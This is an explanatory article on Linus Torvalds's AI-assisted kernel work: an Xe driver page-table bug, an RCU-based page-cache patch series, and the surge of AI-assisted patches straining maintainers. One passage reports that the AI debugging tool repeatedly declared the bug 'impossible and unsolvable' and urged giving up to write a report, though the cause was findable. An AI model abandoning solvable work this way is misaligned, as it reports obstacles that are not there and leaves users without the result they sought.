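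After every cold start, the driver put a page table in those 2 KiB. The graphics card uses page tables to find a program's data in memory. The compression hardware overwrote the table, so the compositor's first job failed. If Torvalds restarted GDM, the screen came back, because the driver put the next page table somewhere else.

That must have made the bug very confusing, because a fault that goes away after a restart looks like a timing problem. It would have been easy to write a workaround that made GDM wait a moment or try again differently. The login screen would then have worked, but the card would have kept overwriting 2 KiB of whatever the driver put there next.

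### The patch that introduced the bug

The faulty line was itself a bug fix, which Matthew Auld of Intel wrote in September 2024. The *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/drm/xe/xe_vram.c* records his explanation. The driver contained an assertion, a built-in check that gives a warning when a value isn't what the programmer expected. On some Battlemage cards, a gap between the compression area and the region next to it triggered the warning. According to Intel's specification, software should round the address up to the nearest 128 KiB, so Auld added the rounding.

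Two people reviewed the patch, and a third, Shuicheng Lin, tested it. Lin also influenced the design of the second version, which moved the rounding to the final address. The patch went into Linux 6.12, and Auld marked it for the stable kernels from 6.10 onwards.

But the driver also uses this address as the end of usable memory, so rounding it up is never safe. The rounding also kept the assertion from catching the error. The assertion compared the address with another multiple of 128 KiB, so the two matched after rounding, even on a card where the reserved area began 2 KiB lower. Rounding made no difference if the area began exactly on a multiple of 128 KiB, which may be why the bug lasted almost two years.

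An AI reviewer would have struggled to find the problem in Auld's patch. The code did what the explanation said, and the explanation cited the manufacturer's specification. The human reviewers had the same information, and perhaps the specification too, and they approved the patch. A reviewer would have had to notice that one number served two purposes and that the specification covered only one of them.

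### What the AI did and what Torvalds did

Torvalds needed 24 debugging patches and 18 boots to find the line. A debugging patch makes the kernel print more information, such as which addresses the driver has handed out, so that the next failure shows more about the bug. The AI tool, which Torvalds didn't name, wrote the patches, analysed the output after each round, and wrote the technical explanation in the commit.

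Underneath, Torvalds added a few paragraphs of his own, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He called it "a debug session from hell" and said that an AI had helped enormously by doing much of the tedious work. He would have liked to call the AI his tireless helper, but it had told him several times that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and that they should just write a report about it. He suspected that the people who trained it "may not be quite as stubborn as I am". When he pushed, it kept adding debugging code and analysing the results faithfully.

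Torvalds decided several times to continue the search, and he was right each time. He also had the only machine known to show the fault, and somebody had to restart it and look at the screen. It isn't clear who first suspected the rounding. In one paragraph, King of Computer Media credits the AI with locating the problem, and in another it credits human stubbornness. Torvalds's message credits the AI with the grunt work.

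Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, thinks Torvalds would have found the line without AI, only more slowly, while somebody who knew nothing about the code would have believed the AI and given up. The second claim seems right to the extent that his knowledge kept him going, but stubbornness matters too. A less experienced person could also have refused to stop, though they would have had more trouble judging whether the next round of debugging code was worth booting the kernel to test.

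If Torvalds had accepted the AI's advice, the result would have been the kind of bug report that maintainers complain about: long and well written, with plenty of real debugging output, but without identifying the cause. Junta, commenting on Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026), thought this explained a lot of the wordy reports he had received. One came with a patch that ignored every error from a certain call and carried on. It seemed to work for the sender because the skipped step happened not to matter on their machine.

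Torvalds checked the cause as well as the symptom, which makes his fix more convincing. Once the driver no longer handed out the disputed memory, he read its contents and found a two-byte marker in every 16 bytes, the pattern the compression hardware writes. This showed that the hardware had been overwriting the page table, whereas a working login screen would only have shown that the page table was now somewhere else.

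How much time the AI saved is harder to say, because programmers are poor judges of this and Torvalds had no similar bug to hunt without AI for comparison. King of Computer Media cites an early 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools made open-source developers 19% slower while the developers believed they were about 20% faster. By February 2026 METR thought the tools were probably speeding developers up more than its earlier estimate suggested. Writing 24 rounds of debugging code and reading the output is tedious, though, and an LLM plausibly does it much faster than a person.

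The fix went into the code for Linux 7.3, and Torvalds also marked it for the stable kernels. A reviewer who knows what the address is for can check the fix in a minute.

### Why reading the same file gets slow

Torvalds's second piece of work was far larger. On 10 October 2026 he published eight patches in a branch named `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`, based on the sixth release candidate of Linux 7.3. They change how programs read files that are already in memory.

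The kernel keeps recently read file data in the page cache so that it doesn't have to fetch the data from the disk again. While a program is reading from the cache, the kernel must not reuse that memory, or the program could receive part of another program's data, perhaps a password. The kernel therefore keeps a counter for each piece of cached memory. A reader adds one to the counter, copies the data and then subtracts one, and the kernel may reuse the memory only when nothing is using it.

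This takes little time for one thread, but when many threads read the same data, they all have to change the same counter. Each processor core works on its own copy of recently used memory, and before it can change the counter it has to take the current copy from whichever core changed it last. Only one core can have it at a time, so the others wait. At 10 million reads a second, the cores make about 20 million changes to the counter every second, to protect reads that may each copy only a few bytes.

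Matthew Wilcox, a kernel developer, raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload, according to Rudra. It can affect databases, web servers and shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use at once. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* says several developers had tried to solve it over the years, with mixed results.

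### Removing the counter

Torvalds had co-developed one of those attempts, *Implement fast short reads* (2025), a patch that added a sequence number to each file's cache. The number changes whenever the kernel removes something from the cache. A reader can note the number, copy the data without touching the shared counter, and then check the number again. If it has changed, the copy may be invalid, and the reader has to start over using the slower method. Reading doesn't change the number, so readers don't interfere with each other.

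Hugh Dickins, a longtime memory-management developer, objected that this made "a fundamental change to speculative page cache assumptions". Torvalds (2025) was surprised that anybody found it scary. He pointed out that the existing code sometimes adds one to the counter of a page that the kernel has already reallocated. He suspected that Dickins accepted this only because it had "been that way forever".

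He had a point, since people do stop noticing the dangers in code they know well. But years of use on many kinds of machines also expose the bugs in old code, and Torvalds made that argument in Mumbai when he defended the kernel's core C code against Rust.

The October 2026 patches use Read-Copy-Update (RCU), a method the kernel already uses in many other places. A reader only marks on its own processor that it is reading, instead of changing a shared counter. This adds very little overhead because no other processor has to change anything. When data leaves the page cache, the kernel sets the memory aside and waits for every read already under way to finish. It can then reuse the memory safely because no reader can still be copying from it.

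The drawback is that some memory is idle during the wait. If a busy server drops 2 GB of cached data a second and the wait is 20 milliseconds, about 40 MB is out of use at any time, which hardly matters on a large machine. If the wait grows to half a second, 1 GB is out of use. The kernel also tends to drop cached data when it is short of memory, so the delay comes when memory is most needed.

### The measurements

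Torvalds tested the patches on his laptop, which has an Intel Core i7-8565U processor with four cores that can run eight threads. Each thread read the same 16 bytes from one cached file over and over. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives the results, here in millions of reads per second:

| Threads | Before | With the patches | Gain |
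|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 | nearly 9 | about 1.1 times |
| 4, on separate cores | 9–12 | 25–26 | 2.1–2.9 times |
| 8 | about 10 | 30–33 | 3–3.3 times |

Without the patches, a single thread needed about 125 nanoseconds for a read, but with eight running, each needed about 800, so together they got only slightly more done than one. The patches cut the eight-thread read time to roughly 250 nanoseconds. That is still about twice the single-thread time, as expected when two threads share each core, so most of the waiting for the counter seems to be gone.

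The test is close to the best case for the patches. Copying 16 bytes takes almost no time, so nearly all the time goes to handling the counter. A program that reads a megabyte at a time would speed up much less. Torvalds had also switched off some of the kernel's security protections. These can add a fixed amount of time to each request a program makes, so the relative gain would probably be smaller with them on. He tested on only one filesystem, ext4.

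A server could also gain more than his laptop did, because it may have a hundred cores contending for the counter instead of four. That might explain the 23-fold gain in a synthetic test reported in a Tom's Hardware headline, which is far more than the laptop figures support. The same headline calls this Torvalds's first AI-assisted patch, but the Xe fix in August came earlier.

### Claude Code's part, and the known problems

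In the commit message, Torvalds credits Claude Code with the code, the test programs, the first draft of the message and the review that found the problems it lists, all "under my direction". He ran the measurements himself. Two days earlier, the Maintainers Summit had dropped the Assisted-by line in favour of explanations like this one. A reviewer can learn from it that Claude Code also wrote the tests, which the old line would not have shown.

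That matters because if Claude Code misunderstood when the kernel may reuse a page, it could have made the same mistake in the code, the tests and the review. Torvalds was the only independent check, and he can't have tested everything on one laptop. The speed measurements wouldn't reveal such a mistake either, because a read that very occasionally returns somebody else's data is just as fast as a correct one.

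According to Linuxiac, most of the message deals with unresolved issues, including how the change affects memory allocation, whether it is compatible with existing code, what it might break and how much overhead the delayed reuse adds. The patches also slow down some reads, especially when a read runs into missing memory pages. A likely reason is that code under ordinary RCU protection isn't allowed to wait. If the program's buffer isn't in memory yet, the kernel has to abandon the fast copy and start again the old way, repeating some of the work.

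Under the "no regressions" policy, any of these could keep the patches out, even with a threefold gain elsewhere.

The branch was not part of the official kernel on 12 October, and the commit message didn't include a target release. The Linux press doesn't seem to have reported a merge or any detailed reviews since then, so the closest thing to a review is Dickins's objection to the 2025 patch, which had a different design. The new design waits before reusing memory instead of checking afterwards. This may be easier to reason about, but it places more demands on the rest of the kernel because it affects every piece of memory that leaves the cache.

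### "Very careful"

On 9 October, the day before he published the branch, Torvalds talked to Hohndel at the Open Source Summit Europe in Prague. "I actually really like using AI," he said. He had thought it was not very good, but now found that it made programming much more enjoyable, as long as he treated it as a tool. He also advised people to be "very careful" with AI in any work that is "real and important".

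He praised vibe coding again and explained its appeal by comparing today's beginners with himself. He started programming around 1981, when computers were simple enough to understand and a beginner's program didn't look so bad next to commercial ones. Today, he said, everybody is used to polished professional software, so beginners find it hard to see their own small efforts as worth anything. AI, which he called a "gateway drug", lets them make something that feels relevant.

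Slashdot's excerpt includes the phrase "mindless band-aid kind of patches", which Torvalds had used in Mumbai. Either he repeated it or ZDNet reused the quotation. If he repeated it, he was still unhappy with other people's AI-written patches while having Claude Code write his own.

Those two opinions are compatible. In June he said that LLMs, in his experience, had not yet reached the level of kernel fixes. The Xe bug, nine weeks later, partly supports this, because the AI would have stopped before finding the cause if left to itself, and the resulting fix was one line long. The October branch challenges the remark more strongly. Claude Code wrote the code for a difficult change to one of the most heavily used parts of the kernel, and that code ran fast enough to be worth measuring, though it is not yet known whether it is correct.

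Torvalds was also more cautious with the eight patches than with the one-line fix. He put the fix straight into the kernel, where anybody can check it against the card's addresses, but kept the patches in a branch with "llm" in its name, along with a long list of reasons not to merge them yet.

Torvalds told the Prague audience, "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at." That is true of his work on the guitar pedal's screen, but not of the branch. He had helped write an earlier solution to the same problem and had argued with Dickins about its details, so he knew what Claude Code was supposed to produce before he asked for it.

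## The volume of AI-assisted work and the load on maintainers

Torvalds kept his eight patches in his own branch, so no other maintainer had to handle them. Almost everyone else's patches go through a maintainer, and there were far more of these patches in 2026 than before.

Linux 7.3, the version on which he had based the branch, came out on 18 October with a record 18,765 commits, not counting merges. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that 3,021 developers wrote them, also a record, and that 807 of those developers were first-time contributors. The table compares this release with Linux 7.0 (*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet, 2026) and with Linux 6.16 from the previous summer (*Some 6.16 development statistics*, Corbet, 2025).

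| Release | Commits | Developers | First-time contributors | Commits per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16, July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 | 7.1 |
| 7.0, April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 | 6.0 |
| 7.3, October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 | 6.2 |

From 6.16 to 7.3, the number of commits rose by 28% and the number of developers by 47%. If every newcomer sent just one patch, the other developers averaged 8.2 commits in 6.16 and 8.1 in 7.3. If AI made the established developers write faster, it doesn't show in this average, perhaps because they spent the time they saved on reviewing.

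So the increase in patches came mostly from additional contributors. This is more tiring for maintainers than getting more patches from people they know, because they can't use past experience to judge how carefully a stranger has checked a patch.

### When the rise began

According to Brockmeier, Torvalds told his Minneapolis audience on 20 May that the last two kernel releases had about 20% more commits than the project had seen for many years. The published totals don't fit this very well. Linux 7.0 had fewer commits than 6.16, and Corbet called its total "fairly typical". Torvalds merged 12,996 commits during the 7.1 merge window, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.1 merge window*. That is only 8% more than the 12,000 he had called typical in Tokyo, and he described the window as "fairly normal stat-wise" in his announcement, *Linux 7.1-rc1*.

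Torvalds may have been thinking of the weeks after the merge window. LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) quotes him as suspecting the same pattern he had seen in 7.0, with more patches than usual, "probably due to AI tooling". The finished 7.1 release was one of the largest ever by number of commits, according to Bootlin, an engineering company that contributes to the kernel.

The rise continued over the summer. LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* counted 13,412 commits, the most since 2024. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in August Torvalds called the sixth release candidate of 7.2 the biggest in years by commit count. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* quotes his announcement of the seventh, in which he said he wasn't "exactly thrilled" about its size and attributed many of the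 fixes to review by AI tools. By October, the total for 7.3 was 32% above that for 7.0, and Torvalds's figure of 20%, which had been too high for 7.0, was now too low.

The number of newcomers had already risen by 7.0, which had 489 first-time contributors. That was 58% more than 6.16 and 46% more than 6.12, which had an unusually high number for its time. Corbet would not be surprised if quite a few of them were using LLMs to find bugs and write patches they would have struggled to produce alone, but he stressed that this was guesswork. A reader, beckmi, pointed out that an LLM can also explain the kernel's code to somebody who has never seen it. If newcomers are getting started this way, some may stay and become reviewers.

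### Other reasons for a large release

Torvalds at first suspected that companies were hurrying to get code into 7.0 because of the round number, as they had with 6.0. He did not blame AI. Neowin's *Why the Linux 7.0 development cycle is off to a volatile start* reports that he attributed the size of one large release candidate to the previous cycle, which had lasted a week longer than usual and left more work waiting.

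Some of the reported growth also depends on what is counted. AMD's graphics drivers include lists of hardware register definitions, which made up about a quarter of the 7.1-rc1 patch and a third of 7.3-rc1. Vaughan-Nichols gives these lists and AI as the two reasons for the record size of 7.3. The lists explain the number of lines but not the 18,765 commits, because one commit can add tens of thousands of lines. Torvalds seldom writes kernel code, but he came fifth in lines changed for 7.0 because he altered a memory-allocation interface that Kees Cook had just introduced across thousands of places in the kernel.

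Commits are a better measure of the load on maintainers, though still a rough one. A one-line correction to a comment counts as much as a new way of allocating memory. Neither measure includes patches that maintainers read and rejected, or earlier versions of patches they accepted.

### Blaming AI for 7.3-rc2

On 6 September Torvalds released 7.3-rc2, which he called a "full fat" release candidate. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, counted 615 commits from 292 contributors. Torvalds wrote that the size might be random, but that "we'll obviously all blame it on AI" because it was easy to blame, whether or not it was the cause. He added a winking face. The only other explanation he offered was a late batch of changes to the code that reports memory errors, which he dismissed as small.

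Techzine's *Linux 7.3-rc2 is packed with changes* explains that a second release candidate is normally quiet. Developers rest after the merge window, and testers need time to run into the new bugs. An LLM finds bugs by reading the code, so it doesn't have to wait for a machine to crash. AI-assisted bug-hunting could therefore fill the week that used to be quiet, which gives Torvalds's joke a sensible basis.

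Constantin pointed out that the Assisted-by tag, still required at the time, could have provided an answer, but that nobody had published a count. LWN later found the tag on 1,884 commits, or 10.2% of those in most of the 7.3 cycle, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026). If rc2 matched that average, about 63 of its 615 commits had the tag.

Even an exact count for rc2 would need a normal rc2 for comparison. If a normal one had 450 commits, for example, this one would have 165 extra, and the 63 tagged commits would account for fewer than half of those. The rest could have come from people who used AI without disclosing it or who didn't use it at all.

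### What the tags leave out

Corbet found an Assisted-by line in only 31 commits in 7.0, and in another 105 of the more than 12,000 waiting in linux-next for the following release. The number rose to 1,884 in 7.3, partly because people used AI more and partly because more of them knew the rule about the line. Torvalds had merged that rule only in February, when developers had already written most of 7.0.

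The later figure still understates LLM use, because many contributors didn't know the rule or ignored it. Some kept quiet for fear of a backlash against LLM users, according to Linux Stans, and few maintainers asked. At the Maintainers Summit in October, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now used LLMs. Part of the gap between his guess and the 10% of commits that disclose LLM use arises because someone who uses an LLM for one patch in twenty still counts as a user. If his guess is right, though, some LLM use probably goes undisclosed.

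Some AI-assisted work would also go unrecorded even if everyone disclosed their AI use honestly. If a stranger uses an LLM to find a bug and a maintainer writes the fix by hand, the maintainer has no obvious reason to credit an AI tool, even though the commit exists because of AI. Torvalds was describing fixes of this kind in August.

Jakub Kicinski's estimate for networking avoids this problem because he looked at what the patches were for. He reported merging 632 patches as fixes and 648 for the next release, and thought that a third to a half of the second group "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications." That is 216 to 324 patches, a share three to five times that of tagged patches in the whole kernel. He was judging by appearance, and networking is probably not typical, since AI-produced bug reports hit it hardest. But even half of his lower estimate, applied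 to all of 7.3, would be about 3,100 commits, three quarters of the rise since 6.16.

Some AI-assisted commits replace work that people would have done by hand, so subtracting them from the total doesn't give the size of the kernel without AI. AI probably accounts for most of the growth in 2026. No other known cause would have raised the number of commits and newcomers so much in six months, and the people closest to the patches mostly agree. This is still a judgement, and it will be harder to check with the tag gone.

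### The Maintainers Summit in Prague

About 30 developers attended the invitation-only summit on 8 October, and LLMs were the main topic. The decision to stop requiring the Assisted-by line came out of a discussion that was partly about the lack of time. Jonathan Corbet said the group should either enforce the rule or drop it. Enforcing it would have required maintainers to ask every contributor one more question.

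Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit that they used AI, and he worried that a compulsory tag might scare them away from the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said this would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Bergmann had a point, because beginners, unlike LLMs, learn from advice. But people who hide their use of AI would presumably also add a tag denying it.

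Much of the discussion was about making AI-generated patches and AI reviews less of a burden, according to InternetUA's *Творець Linux Лінус Торвальдс пояснив свій підхід до використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the talk Torvalds gave the next day. He told that audience that the real limit was how many changes people could review properly without exhausting themselves. The maintainers don't seem to have agreed on any measure to reduce the load apart from asking for the information in cover letters.

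Torvalds said he ends every session with an LLM by having it clean up the code for a couple of hours, for example by checking that the comments match what the code does. This habit would help if others copied it. LPAR, quoting LWN's report of the summit, adds that it takes more computing than people get for free. So the newcomers whose patches most need cleaning up may be the least able to pay for it.

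Attendees at the summit also discussed companies that use LLMs to maintain private versions of the kernel, and saw little they could do about them. These companies send maintainers fewer patches, but if they stop contributing publicly altogether, the project also loses the reviewing their employees used to do.

### The largest merge window, and a good sign from BPF

The merge window for Linux 7.4 closed on 1 November with 19,671 commits, according to a count by the news site Phoronix cited in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). The count probably includes merges, which numbered about a thousand in the 7.1 window. Even without merges, Torvalds took in roughly as many commits in two weeks as in the whole 7.3 cycle.

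Torvalds again doubted that AI was the only reason for the size of the 7.4 merge window. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) mentions that people expected 7.4 to be the next long-term release, which developers keep supplying with fixes for years, so companies had good reason to get their code into it. Much of the apparent size also came from automated edits with Coccinelle, the older rewriting tool, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). A program made those edits too, but it followed fixed rules that a reviewer can check once for all of them.

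The second release candidate, on 8 November, was also large, partly because Torvalds had been busy and had left some code out of rc1. He also attributed much of the size to "various AI fixes" and wrote that he would stop repeating this, since "we can just take it for granted."

In the same announcement, Torvalds passed on a report from Alexei Starovoitov that fixes in his subsystem, BPF, were now coming in faster than new bug reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

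Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported this in its headline as BPF having more AI-written fixes than bug reports, but Torvalds didn't say who or what had written the fixes. The Register, in the article excerpted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), suggested that the worst might be over, but one subsystem is weak evidence for that.

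Starovoitov's claim is believable for BPF, where developers had been using AI reviews for about a year. If it is true, the number of unfixed reports there is falling, but he gave no figures. Each fix is also a patch that somebody has to review, so a subsystem's reviewers can fall further behind even as developers work through its bug reports.

### Reviewers who cut back

Lorenzo Stoakes had already reduced his reviewing in the spring, and he reduced it again in the week after Torvalds's announcement. He wrote to LKML that there were so many AI-generated series that he could no longer generally review patches outside the areas he maintains. He apologised and said he wanted to make his inbox "a little more manageable". He told The Register that AI was part of the reason. He said he had gone from seeing AI-generated work once a week to seeing it daily, and that it then became "half of what I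 see in review".

Stoakes's estimate of half is five times the share of tagged commits in 7.3 and matches the top of Kicinski's range. He dislikes generated code and had earlier suspected a stranger's patches on weak evidence, so his estimate may be too high. He also sees patches that never get into the kernel, and AI-generated patches may well be more common among those.

Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up those duties because of AI slop and a shortage of people, and warned that "we're only at the start of this". Kicinski has not stepped back, but he called the networking maintainers "completely overwhelmed, of course".

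Losing a few reviewers matters because there was already little spare review capacity. Corbet found a Reviewed-by tag on 54% of the commits in 7.0, so nearly half went in without a formal review by anyone other than the maintainer who accepted them. Some employers offset the patches they submit by handling other people's. Bootlin's engineers contributed 116 commits to 7.1 and reviewed or merged 137 patches from others. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, encourages this in networking by publishing scores based roughly on the number of patches a person reviews minus the number they post. A newcomer who posts ten patches and reviews none scores about minus ten, and 7.3 had 807 newcomers.

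### Why a backlog grows, and when AI review helps

A hypothetical subsystem has five reviewers who can each spare 20 hours a week. A patch takes an hour to review, so they can handle 100 a week. In 2025 they receive 95 a week and keep up. In 2026 the number rises by 20%, to 114, and they fall behind by 14 patches a week. After a nine-week release cycle, 126 patches are waiting. After a year there are 728, and a new patch waits more than seven weeks for review.

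Thus, when volume rises by 20%, maintainers who were keeping up with their subsystem's patches fall behind and never catch up. The wait also creates work, because a patch that applied in March may no longer apply in May, so its author has to revise it and someone has to review it again.

AI review helps if it reduces the time people spend on each patch. In this example, the reviewers need to save a little over seven minutes per patch to keep up. The table shows what happens if AI review saves them 15 minutes because authors fix their obvious mistakes first, or adds five minutes because reviewers also have to check its comments.

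| Invented case | Patches arriving per week | Reviewers' time per patch | Patches they can review per week | Change in backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 95 | 60 minutes | 100 | None |
| 20% more patches | 114 | 60 minutes | 100 | +14 |
| AI review saves time | 114 | 45 minutes | 133 | −19 until it is gone |
| AI review costs time | 114 | 65 minutes | 92 | +22 |
| One of the five reviewers stops | 114 | 60 minutes | 80 | +34 |

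The same tool could produce either of the middle results, depending on its false positives and who reads its comments first. Torvalds said in Prague that some subsystem maintainers now expect a patch to have gone through Sashiko before they accept it. If the author deals with the comments before a maintainer opens the email, the maintainer avoids most of the checking. If the author can't tell the true comments from the false ones, the maintainer also has to sort them.

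The last row shows why a decision like Stoakes's is reasonable for him but hard on everyone else. When he stops reviewing, the patches still need review, so they wait for the remaining reviewers, who then have more reason to cut back themselves.

AI review can also add patches. If one review in ten turns up an old bug that needs fixing, the 114 patches lead to about 11 more. At 45 minutes per patch, the reviewers would then need 94 of their 100 hours, and the backlog would still shrink, but much more slowly. An LLM can also save little of the time spent deciding whether the kernel should have a feature at all, or whether its author will still be around to maintain it in two years.

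Kicinski called the networking maintainers overwhelmed even though they were already running several leading models on the patches. He wrote that "the LLMs can only do so much."
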